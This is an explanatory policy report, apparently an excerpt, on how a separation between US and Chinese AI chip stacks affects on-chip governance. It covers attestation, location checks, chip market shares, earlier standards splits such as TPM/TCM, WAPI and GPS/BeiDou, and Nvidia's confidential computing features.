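# How a split between US and Chinese AI chips would affect on-chip governance

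## What on-chip governance is and how far AI hardware has split

On-chip governance is the use of features in AI chips that let someone other than the owner check or limit what the chips do. A regulator or foreign inspector might use these features to learn where a chip is, which software it runs or how much computing it has done, without entering the data center or reading the owner's data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are appealing to govern because they are physical objects that a country can count and withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. A few companies also dominate the supply: Nvidia of the United States in chip design, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacturing, and ASML of the Netherlands in the machines that chip factories use.

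Most proposals took that concentration for granted. Anyone who could persuade or compel Nvidia to add a feature could get it into nearly every chip that mattered. China is now replacing Nvidia's chips with its own, and a feature that the US government requires Nvidia to add will not appear in a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. How much this matters depends on what the checks are for and how complete the split is.

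### The stack and the checks

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can handle many kinds of computation. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, sells a line called Ascend and calls the design a neural processing unit (NPU). Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, link many accelerators for a single job. O'Gara and colleagues gave the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

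An accelerator is one layer in a stack, and two countries can have separate products at one layer while still sharing another. A factory makes the chip, and fast memory feeds it data. Firmware, the low-level software inside the device, starts and controls it. Links carry data from chip to chip, programming software turns a developer's code into instructions, and a cloud service rents the finished system to customers.

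On-chip checks rely on a root of trust, a small part of the chip with a secret key that the maker fixes at manufacture. The chip signs its messages with the key, and a recipient checks the signature against the maker's certificate for that chip. This works only if the key stays secret, because anyone with a copy, whether a thief who extracted it or a maker who kept one, can sign a false report that looks exactly like a true one.

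Attestation is a signed report from a chip that identifies the chip and the software it is running. A remote party compares the report with known-good records to check whether the chip is genuine and its software is approved.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message, or ping, from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A quick enough reply can prove that the chip is outside China.

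Usage metering counts the computation a chip performs, in a form an outside party can rely on. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Some designs go beyond reporting and restrict what a chip can do. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes "offline licensing", in which a chip uses up a license as it computes and slows down or stops once the license runs out. The paper also proposes limiting how many chips can communicate with each other at high speed, so that a buyer cannot combine exported chips into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

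Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features necessary for on-chip governance, according to CNAS, and Google uses similar ones to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But makers do not usually design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and both main purposes of on-chip governance involve such attackers.

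### Policing exports and verifying a treaty

Export control enforcement has driven most US interest in on-chip governance. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the Commerce Department has had no reliable way to know who holds a chip after it leaves the country. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A location check could expose this kind of diversion, and the US Chip Security Act focuses on such checks.

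This kind of checking is one-sided. The US checks chips that a US company designed, using keys that the same company certified, and the buyer is the party under suspicion. The US government can trust Nvidia's records without China's agreement, and the buyer doesn't have to believe the result. No one needs a report from an Ascend chip in a Chinese data center, because the chip was never exported from the US and so there is no diversion to detect.

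Verifying a treaty is a different task. O'Gara and colleagues warn of a race in which each party breaks the rules because it suspects its rivals of doing the same. Reliable evidence of compliance could ease that suspicion. But if the US and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, American inspectors would have to trust reports from Ascend chips, whose maker and owner both answer to the Chinese government. Chinese inspectors would have to trust reports from Nvidia chips, which Beijing has already alleged contain backdoors. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against tampering by attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors", but under a treaty that state may have helped design the chip.

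A split in hardware harms export enforcement and treaty verification in different ways. Export enforcement relies on checking American chips, so it covers less of China's computing as those chips become a smaller share of it. Treaty verification already had a trust problem when Nvidia supplied everyone, because China would have had to rely on an American company's keys. With two suppliers, the US would also have to rely on a Chinese company's keys.

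### How far each layer has separated

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and SMIC, a Chinese contract manufacturer, makes Huawei's. SMIC is well behind TSMC. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC with equivalent processes, and that JP Morgan estimates it takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Huawei Ascend chips, compared with about three months at TSMC. Chinese factories still depend on deep-ultraviolet lithography, an older way of printing circuits, while Chinese machines for the newer extreme-ultraviolet method are still in development, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). ASML sold deep-ultraviolet machines to China for years, so the rival factories use some of the same equipment.

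Memory is a tighter constraint. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. Huawei has developed its own version with the Chinese memory maker CXMT, but Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how fast CXMT could raise production. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR has risen from about 60,000 yuan early in 2026 to more than 80,000, which Huxiu attributes mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory.

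US and Chinese AI chips have separate designs, and some Chinese chips now outperform the weaker ones that Nvidia made for China. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites Morgan Stanley data in which Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 produce text 50 to 150% faster than Nvidia's H20. The H20 is far from Nvidia's best chip, so this doesn't show that the best Chinese chips match the best US ones.

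Nvidia and Huawei link their chips differently, which directly affects governance. Nvidia uses NVLink to connect chips inside a cabinet and InfiniBand to connect cabinets, so data must change protocol when it moves between cabinets. Huawei's UnifiedBus uses one protocol throughout. According to Huawei's own figures, reported in 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), a packet crosses from the short-range network to the long-range one in about 150 nanoseconds, roughly a tenth of the time conversion usually takes, and a million chips can work as one computer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links so that an outsider can verify which chips belong to a cluster. Engineers who built that for NVLink would have to build and test it again for UnifiedBus.

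Chipmakers' software platforms are splitting, but the programming tools built on top of them are converging. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's platform. Huawei's alternative is CANN, and the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads has MUSA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for CANN, according to The Next Web. It has since released tools that let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend hardware, which saves them much of the rewriting. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip unit, argues that new compiler languages are closing the remaining gap. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's tools support his claim. Portable code weakens any limit that applies to only one hardware and software stack, because a developer who meets the limit can move to the other.

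Cloud services overlap more than data center locations suggest. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is going to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle and Nebius, while Alibaba and Baidu run clouds in China and design their own chips. But Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips that never enter China. Congress was already considering a bill to restrict this, the Remote Access Security Act, when CNAS published its paper.

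### What the market figures count

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). President Trump later agreed to sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but by then Beijing was encouraging buyers to choose domestic products.

The most detailed count since then comes from the market researcher IDC. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reports IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Suppliers shipped 2.008 million accelerators in China, including 678,000 from Nvidia (34%) and 572,000 from Huawei (28%). A year earlier, Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million and Huawei a little over 300,000, so Nvidia's lead over Huawei shrank from nearly 4:1 to 1.2:1.

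IDC also found that accelerators other than GPUs had overtaken GPUs for the first time, rising almost 80% to 1.016 million units while GPUs fell 26% to 991,000. This is weaker evidence about training than about the market as a whole, because GPUs are the usual choice for training and many of the other chips do narrower work, such as running finished models. Unit counts also don't measure how powerful the chips are.

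Other firms measure the market differently. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a forecast for AI servers by TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei. The Next Web reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts a 62% share for Huawei, more than double IDC's figure. The gap suggests that the bank counted only sales of Chinese chips, or measured revenue instead of units.

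| Who counted | What they counted | Foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4%, Hygon 3% |
| TrendForce | China's AI server market, forecast for 2026 | 21% in all | Chip suppliers 56%, internet companies' own chips 23% |
| Morgan Stanley | China's "domestic AI accelerator market", forecast for 2026 | No figure | Huawei 62%, Cambricon 14%, Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each |

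These figures all seem to conflict with Huang's remark, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that in China "we have now dropped to zero". Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter also assumes no revenue from data-center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. That outlook covers Nvidia's own future sales, while IDC counted chips that had already reached the Chinese market.

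Most of the Nvidia chips in IDC's count must have been something other than H200s sold under US licenses. Huxiu reports that Nvidia told investors in August that licensed H200 sales had brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-center revenue for the quarter, or less than $890 million. IDC's count works out at about 339,000 Nvidia chips a quarter. If they had all been licensed H200s, their average price would have been under $2,700, while Huawei's 950PR costs around $11,000. The periods do not match exactly, but that mismatch is far too small to explain the gap.

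IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% share of China's data center AI chip market by product or state whether it includes the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The chips could be weaker models that need no license, stock that resellers brought in, smuggled goods or a mixture. So nobody has publicly accounted for several hundred thousand accelerators. Attestation and location checks are supposed to show which chips they are and how they reached China.

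Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in the autumn of 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure but that Ascend should already be ahead on the data Huawei could count. Huawei gave no share or method. IDC had Nvidia 106,000 chips ahead at midyear, though Huawei could have closed that gap by the time Xu spoke if the trend of the previous twelve months continued. Xu may also have been leaving out Nvidia chips that arrived through channels Huawei cannot track. Until Huawei publishes figures, IDC's ranking is the better guide.

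### Several Chinese makers, and the hold of Nvidia on training

The term "the Chinese stack" covers several separate stacks. Huawei has its Ascend NPUs and CANN software. Cambricon sells the Siyuan series, which has a different architecture. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, makes the Zhenwu line, and Kunlunxin is Baidu's chip business. Hygon also supplies AI chips, and Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX compete in GPUs. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers in IDC's count increased their shipments over the year, so Huawei's rise has not driven the others out of the market.

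The Next Web expects this variety to make more work for developers, who may have to support several platforms at once. It would also make inspection harder, because inspectors would need keys and firmware records from every maker for any check that depends on them. An agreement that covered Huawei alone would have missed well over a third of the Chinese accelerators in IDC's count. Beijing could impose a common standard, but the makers have built their products without one.

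Nvidia has kept its strongest hold on frontier training, as Li (2026) reported in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, an article for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. This is partly because researchers constantly change the design of their models, and GPUs handle those changes better than chips built for particular operations. Running a finished model for millions of users is steadier work, and it earns Chinese companies most of their AI revenue.

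The evidence for Nvidia's dominance is weaker than the evidence on shipments because it rests on industry observers' judgment rather than a count of training runs by chip. Some evidence also points against that dominance. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C "supernodes", large groups of tightly linked chips, by September 2026, and it says China's leading AI laboratories need clusters of about 200,000 accelerators. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was working with Huawei to influence the design of future chips, which could move more training onto Ascend. For now, American chips probably account for a larger share of the computing that most worries governments than their 34% share of shipments suggests.

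The split is much further along inside China than outside. A two-stack world, in which a US-led and a China-led stack each supply a large share of AI computing and have few components in common, has not arrived. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers in a single quarter of 2026, about nine times what Huawei expects from AI chips in the whole year. Revenue is a rough proxy for computing power, and worse than worldwide chip counts, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that Nvidia supplies most of the world outside China. Huawei sells only small quantities abroad and has no plans yet for a full expansion, because it cannot make enough chips for its customers at home. Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's perhaps later.

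## What earlier splits in technical standards show

US and Chinese AI chips do not yet share any governance features, so the best evidence on whether rival designs can work together comes from older technologies. China has had its own version of four such technologies: the security chip in ordinary computers, Wi-Fi encryption, mobile networks and satellite navigation.

A technical standard is a specification that lets products from different makers work together. Two standards can differ in their formats (the commands and signals that devices exchange) and in their cryptographic algorithms (the mathematical procedures for encrypting and signing data). Even when these match, each side may hold its own secret keys, run its own product certification office, or keep the other side's products out of its market. Engineers can usually fix mismatched formats or algorithms. The other differences are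 about who has authority over the equipment, and they have lasted much longer.

### The security chip in ordinary computers

The closest precedent for on-chip governance is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor. It stores secret keys, records which software a computer loads as it starts, and can sign that record for another computer to check. The TPM is a root of trust, and its signed record is a form of attestation. More than two billion devices contain one, according to *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025), an article from Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification.

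China developed its own version, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* (Breznitz and Murphree, 2013), a report for a US congressional commission, lists it among a dozen technologies for which China wrote its own standard between 1993 and 2010.

Market access was part of this split from early on. China's Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA) has regulated encryption for business use since 1999. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank with a database of trade restrictions, reports that in 2007 OSCCA began to treat TPMs as products whose core function is encryption, so foreign-owned companies could no longer make or sell them in China, even through a Chinese subsidiary. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015), written from inside the industry, describes the same rule as barring anyone from selling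 or using foreign encryption products in China, although the rule did not affect software.

Chinese chipmakers gained a protected market. Foreign governments and companies complained that China used domestic standards and certifications to make its own companies more competitive (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). But China also had a security reason to avoid foreign TPMs, because their makers could have kept copies of the keys.

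The algorithms were different too. China published three that do the same jobs as widely used international ones:

| Chinese algorithm | What it does | International counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Signs data and sets up shared keys, using a 256-bit private key | ECDSA P-256 (signatures) |
| SM3 | Reduces a file to a 256-bit fingerprint, or hash | SHA-256 |
| SM4 | Encrypts data in 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key | AES-128 |

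The Chinese algorithms match their counterparts in size but are not compatible with them. SM3 and SHA-256 turn the same file into two unrelated fingerprints, and a computer that supports only ECDSA cannot check an SM2 signature. The older TPM, version 1.2, used two fixed algorithms, RSA and SHA-1, so a module with Chinese algorithms needed a separate specification.

TPM 2.0 removed that obstacle with a feature called algorithm agility. Each key, signature and hash carries a number that identifies its algorithm, and the receiving software uses the number to choose the right procedure. A TPM can keep two records of the same startup, one in SHA-256 and one in SM3. Adding an algorithm takes a new number and some new code instead of a new standard.

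TPM 2.0 includes SM2, SM3 and SM4, and its international edition, ISO/IEC 11889:2015, cites the Chinese standards that define them (ISO catalogue entry, 2015). China, the United States and Russia all voted to approve the international edition, as the Trusted Computing Group reported in *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015). The cooperation continued in 2020, when the Trusted Computing Group added support for SM2 encryption to a draft, based on a proposal from members of its Greater China forum.

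China's specification has moved closer to the international one, TPM 2.0. The National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), which replaced a 2012 version, gives its commands the prefix TCM2, while TPM 2.0 uses TPM2. The startup command in each has the same three outcomes: a full reset, a restart that keeps some settings, and a resume that keeps nearly all of them. Both modules also record software in the same way. They join the fingerprint of each new component to the value already in a register, hash the two together and store the result, so later removing or reordering an entry would change the final value.

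By 2020, engineers had dealt with most of the differences in format and algorithm, but the chips are still separate. Lenovo's server manual *TCM/TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* states that the integrated TPM is not supported in mainland China, where customers can install an adapter instead. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* specifies either a TCM or a TPM from NationZ, a Chinese chipmaker. Microsoft similarly shipped its Surface computers in China with a NationZ chip, according to the blogger kurtsh (2019).

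A shared specification doesn't guarantee that every feature works, either. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, one NationZ module for the Chinese market cannot support TPM encryption in ESXi, a popular program for running several virtual computers on one server. Dell's customers elsewhere can use this feature with the standard module.

The chips stayed separate because OSCCA certified manufacturers as well as products, so a foreign company could not qualify just by adding the required algorithms. Li and Liu explain that OSCCA would not certify a common chip that ran the Chinese algorithms in software. The product had to come from an approved manufacturer and pass an examination in front of eight to ten experts. OSCCA did all the testing, with no independent laboratory involved, and it also issued the certificates and promoted the market for certified products.

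China has since loosened these rules on paper. Its Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, made certification voluntary for most commercial products and promised equal treatment to foreign-invested companies. But regulators still decide which products the certification scheme covers, and they added trusted modules in 2022, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, has urged OSCCA to include international algorithms alongside Chinese ones in its catalogue of cryptographic technologies.

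### WAPI and Wi-Fi encryption

The first widely used encryption for Wi-Fi, called Wired Equivalent Privacy, was easy to break. In 2001 China's information ministry set up a group to write a more secure alternative, which became WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, also thought Wi-Fi's security needed work and was preparing a replacement called 802.11i.

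The trouble began in November 2003, when Chinese regulators announced that from December 1 nobody in China could make, import or sell wireless networking products that did not comply with WAPI (Gao, *WAPI*, 2008). They treated WAPI's encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to only 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign companies would have to license it through a manufacturing agreement with one of the 11, some of which were their competitors.

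IEEE offered to incorporate WAPI into 802.11i, which might have settled the technical difference but would not have decided who could have the algorithm or on what terms. The chipmaker Broadcom feared it would have to expose its designs, and Intel announced in April 2004 that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. On the Chinese side, only the computer maker Founder had certified products by then. Its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and cost too much to make, so China had no usable substitute for the Wi-Fi equipment it was about to ban.

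Trade negotiators ended the standoff in April 2004, when China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely and the United States promised to ease restrictions on some high-tech exports. China then told government agencies to favor domestic wireless technology in their purchases and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve WAPI. In the ballot that closed in March 2006, eight of 30 countries voted for WAPI, while 24 of 31 voted for 802.11i.

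China called the process unfair, and it had some grounds for complaint. The United States had denied visas to three of China's five representatives for an earlier meeting on the two proposals, and some ISO members noticed intense lobbying by IEEE during the ballot. But a fairer process would not have resolved the concern of some members, who said they could not rule out a backdoor in WAPI because China had not disclosed parts of the technology, including the security algorithm.

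Disclosure can remove that objection. WAPI's cipher is now public under the name SM4, the same algorithm that went into TPM 2.0 with approving votes from 23 countries. Once it was published, outside experts could examine it, whatever they thought of the government that issued it. This is one reason to expect more agreement about algorithms than about chips, which can differ from their published designs.

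WAPI and 802.11i never merged, but they coexist because manufacturers put both in the same device. Breznitz and Murphree report that China's three mobile carriers demanded WAPI in every phone on their networks, so phone makers added it alongside 802.11i. ECIPE lists this as an unpublished requirement for wireless equipment since 2009. IWNComm, the Chinese company that created WAPI, probably benefited most. About half its revenue came from licensing its patents in the standard, which was unusual for a Chinese technology company of that period.

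### TD-SCDMA and the return to one mobile standard

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks split at a deeper level, in the radio signal. Europe and Japan backed a standard called WCDMA, US companies backed CDMA2000, and China proposed TD-SCDMA. In TD-SCDMA, a phone and a base station took turns on the same frequency, while the other two standards used separate frequencies for sending and receiving. A phone built for one network could not use another unless its maker added the hardware for it.

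All three had international approval. *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting* (Whalley, Zhou and An, 2009) explains that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had hoped to merge the competing proposals. Instead, it recommended five radio interfaces in 2000, including TD-SCDMA. The German company Siemens helped China's case as a joint developer of the technology. International approval doesn't show that systems are compatible, because a body that works by consensus may accept everyone's proposal.

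TD-SCDMA, China's 3G standard, left the country dependent on foreign technology. Breznitz and Murphree found that foreign companies held more than 70% of the 148 patents filed in China on its basic method, while its leading Chinese developer, Datang, contributed only 9% of the patents in the standard. China did not formally launch it until the last day of 2008, six or seven years after 3G became available in other countries.

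Chinese equipment makers gained a lot from using TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard, as a bargaining tool. Nine companies behind WCDMA capped the royalties they asked of Chinese companies at less than 5% of the hardware's sale price, far below the rate for others. Huawei used the threat of TD-SCDMA to negotiate lower payments to Qualcomm, which held key CDMA patents. Breznitz and Murphree argue that cheaper licenses, rather than success in the market, may be the main reason China kept writing its own standards. If so, China may sometimes develop a separate standard in order to negotiate better terms for using foreign ones. That is unlikely to be its aim with AI chips, because China wants a supply that the United States cannot cut off, which cheaper licenses would not provide.

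The split ended with the fourth-generation standard, LTE, which Chinese companies and institutes helped to write inside 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that sets mobile specifications. CCSA (2012), China's communications standards association, reported that China had submitted 45% of the contributions on TD-LTE, the version in which sending and receiving share a frequency. China Mobile's *Implementing LTE FDD/TDD Convergence Network in the age of Mobile Internet* (2013) describes LTE as the first unified technology for both kinds of radio spectrum and gives the benefits as a larger equipment market and easier roaming. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, also treats the two versions as essentially one standard.

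The commercial difference was large. China Mobile took 14 quarters to move 10% of its 2G connections to TD-SCDMA, its 3G standard, and GSMA Intelligence expected moving the same share from 3G to 4G to take about half as long. 5G had a single 3GPP radio standard from the start.

Even with a shared standard, governments kept controlling which equipment could use it. The LTE specification lets operators choose between a Chinese encryption algorithm called ZUC and others. But ECIPE reports that in 2012 China's industry ministry informally announced that TD-LTE networks in China could use only Chinese algorithms such as ZUC, and that companies also faced demands to hand over source code for testing. In 2022 the United States stopped approving new Huawei telecommunications equipment for sale. Huawei's 5G equipment follows the same standard as its competitors', but American officials objected to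 the company itself, so no change to the standard could have satisfied them.

### GPS and BeiDou

Satellite navigation shows how two systems can work together while each government keeps control of its own. The US Space Force operates GPS. China built BeiDou to avoid depending on an American military system, and completed its global network in 2020.

GPS and BeiDou satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. It needs four satellites because it has four unknowns: three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The two systems keep slightly different time, so a receiver that combines them has a fifth unknown, the gap between the system clocks, and one more satellite is enough to solve for it. The systems also use slightly different coordinate frames, but the difference is small enough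 for ordinary users to ignore.

The US and Chinese governments made the engineering easier by cooperating on signals. In a 2017 joint statement, they declared that newer civilian signals from GPS and BeiDou were interoperable. These signals share a center frequency, so one antenna and radio can receive both. Users benefit most in cities, where buildings block many satellites from view.

Ownership never converged, and each government controls its own satellites and ground stations and keeps the keys to its encrypted military signals. Civilian users can accept this because a receiver only picks up signals. It needs no certificate from either government, and its maker can build it from published specifications. It can also compare the systems. If BeiDou began to broadcast false data, a receiver that calculated its position from each system separately would get two different results.

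GPS and BeiDou can be checked against each other because both measure the position of the same receiver. An inspector can't check an Ascend chip's report against an Nvidia chip's in this way, because the report describes only the Ascend chip and no Nvidia chip has measured the same thing. An inspector who doubts the report needs evidence from outside the chip.

### Whether AI hardware has a shared base

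A 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that the internet and telephone systems have split on the surface but never in their underlying standards. China's Great Firewall blocks foreign websites, for example, but Chinese networks still use the same basic protocols as networks elsewhere. A network becomes more valuable as it reaches more people, so leaving it means losing much of that value.

The older cases support the explanation better than the rule. Wi-Fi's reach clearly worked against WAPI, because more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i by the time of the ISO vote. But 3G split at the base for several years, and the value of a common network reunited it only when operators were replacing their equipment anyway. GPS and BeiDou reverse the pattern, with separate satellites at the base and a shared receiver at the surface.

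| Case | What differed | How products came to work together | What stayed separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM and TCM | Commands, algorithms, certification | One specification with both sets of algorithms | Certification and the chips sold in mainland China |
| WAPI and Wi-Fi | Encryption method, access to the algorithm | Devices that contain both | The two protocols |
| TD-SCDMA and other 3G | Radio signal | A common successor | National rules on equipment and encryption |
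| GPS and BeiDou | Satellites, clocks, signals | Receivers that use both | Ownership, control and military keys |

AI hardware is under much less pressure than phones to share a common standard. A phone is nearly useless if it cannot reach other phones, but a cluster of Ascend chips can train a model without exchanging data with an Nvidia cluster. The Caixin commentary reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that hardware can split because a few governments and companies control the supply, while models that anyone can download will keep crossing the border.

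The two sides share some technology, including internet protocols, downloadable models and, increasingly, programming tools that run on both kinds of chip. An inspector can't use any of these to determine which chip did a piece of work. The security modules in the servers that hold the accelerators (TPMs and TCMs) are closer to a shared basis for inspection, because they now have similar commands. But these modules normally record the software that starts the server and don't count what the accelerators do afterward.

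Exports could create some pressure for common standards. Breznitz and Murphree found that Huawei and other Chinese companies with large foreign sales tended to favor international standards because those helped them sell more. But for now, nearly all of Huawei's AI chips go to customers in China, so the company has less reason to favor common standards for them. A common format for governance features would therefore probably have to come from an agreement between governments or a requirement on manufacturers.

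The engineering for such a format looks manageable. China published SM2 and SM3 in 2010 and SM4 in 2012, and by 2015 all three were part of an international standard. Certification is the harder problem. Engineers can bridge a technical split, meaning a difference in formats or algorithms, with a translator, a shared specification or a device that supports both. In a certification split, each side relies on its own authority to vouch for equipment and does not accept the other's. An American computer with the right software can confirm that an SM2 signature matches a particular key, but not that the key exists only inside a genuine chip or that the laboratory that examined the chip was honest.

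Companies sometimes accept the other side's authority. Microsoft was willing to put a Chinese security chip in computers for Chinese customers because that let it sell those computers. An American treaty inspector has no commercial reason to accept a Chinese certificate. Governments could agree to accept each other's certificates or inspections under set conditions, which is called mutual recognition, but none of the four cases produced such an agreement for security equipment.

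These earlier cases differ most from AI chips in what the owner wants. People who bought laptops, phones and navigation receivers generally wanted the shared standard to work. The owner of an AI chip under inspection may want the check to fail, and this changes which designs are safe. Support for two algorithms or two certifiers is convenient for a willing user. But if an inspector accepts a report under either certifier, a cheating owner needs to corrupt only the weaker one. Requiring both certifiers to approve each chip would close that gap, but it would also let either government block the other's chips by refusing to certify them.

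Physical protection also matters more when the owner is unwilling. The Trusted Computing Group explains that a separate TPM chip can be built to resist tampering, while a TPM integrated into a larger chip is not designed specifically to do so. Giving up that protection to save money is often acceptable in a laptop, whose owner has little reason to attack its security chip, but not in an AI cluster under inspection.

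WAPI is one encouraging precedent because Chinese carriers got it into phones even though foreign manufacturers had fought the original mandate. Control of a large market can therefore be enough to get an unwanted feature built. But phone owners had no reason to disable WAPI and could use ordinary Wi-Fi instead, whereas an AI chip's governance feature would have to keep working when its owner wanted to avoid it.

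## Attestation when each side certifies its own chips

A location reading or a usage count is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, so both depend on attestation, the chip's signed report about itself. American and Chinese engineers already describe attestation in the same terms, and Nvidia and Huawei both offer hardware that can do it. But the two companies have no certifier in common, so anyone relying on a report from either company's chip has to trust that company.

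### How attestation works

Engineers from both countries helped write the common description of attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the roles and messages for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The five authors worked at Intel, Microsoft, Huawei, Sandelman Software Works and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. The IETF approved the document only as information. No company has to follow it, and it leaves the exact message formats to others.

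Attestation usually works like this:

1. At the factory, the maker fixes a secret key in the chip. It also issues an endorsement, a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model.
2. When the chip starts, code in its read-only memory takes a fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it. Engineers call this measured boot.
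3. The verifier, meaning the party that checks the chip, sends it a fresh and unpredictable number, or nonce.
4. The chip signs the nonce together with the fingerprints and sends back the result.
5. The verifier checks the chip's signature, then the maker's signature on the endorsement.
6. The verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values, the fingerprints of known-good software. These usually come from the maker too.
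7. The verifier applies its own rules and passes a verdict to whoever has to act on it.

The nonce stops an owner from resending an old report. It proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number, but the fingerprints inside could still date from a startup months earlier. A verifier that wants to know what is running now needs software that keeps measuring, or has to make the chip restart.

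Measured boot also keeps software from reporting on itself, because each layer measures the next. But nothing measures the first layer, which is read-only code. A verifier accepts that code and the signing key only because the chip's maker endorses them, which makes them the root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. A company that buys chips from Nvidia has in effect already chosen to trust Nvidia, but a Chinese treaty inspector has not.

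### What Nvidia's chips can report

Nvidia and Huawei developed attestation for cloud customers rather than inspectors. A hospital that rents AI chips, for example, may want proof that the cloud company's staff cannot read its patients' records. Both chipmakers therefore offer confidential computing, which processes data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. The customer releases its data only after the chip passes attestation.

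Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the design extends protection from the main processor (CPU) to the GPU. The CPU must supply its own trusted execution environment (TEE), which on H100 systems comes from AMD or Intel. A verifier of the whole system therefore has to accept endorsements from both Nvidia and the CPU maker.

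The basic mode covers one GPU. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which puts eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches between them into one protected virtual machine. Attestation then covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted to gain speed, so someone who tapped the wires between the GPUs could read it. A cloud customer might accept that risk because its main worry is an administrator who can log in. The risk is greater in a treaty inspection, because the inspected party owns the building and can open the servers.

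Support for confidential computing on the next generation, Blackwell, came in stages. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) listed only single-GPU modes for Blackwell, while its white paper on secure AI also describes a mode for several GPUs. When Nvidia tested confidential computing on Blackwell with Qwen 3.5, a Chinese language model, it found little loss of speed.

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection in the rack, including NVLink. The system is in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, and cloud companies including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia also designs the rack's CPUs, so a verifier now has to rely only on Nvidia, rather than on AMD or Intel as well.

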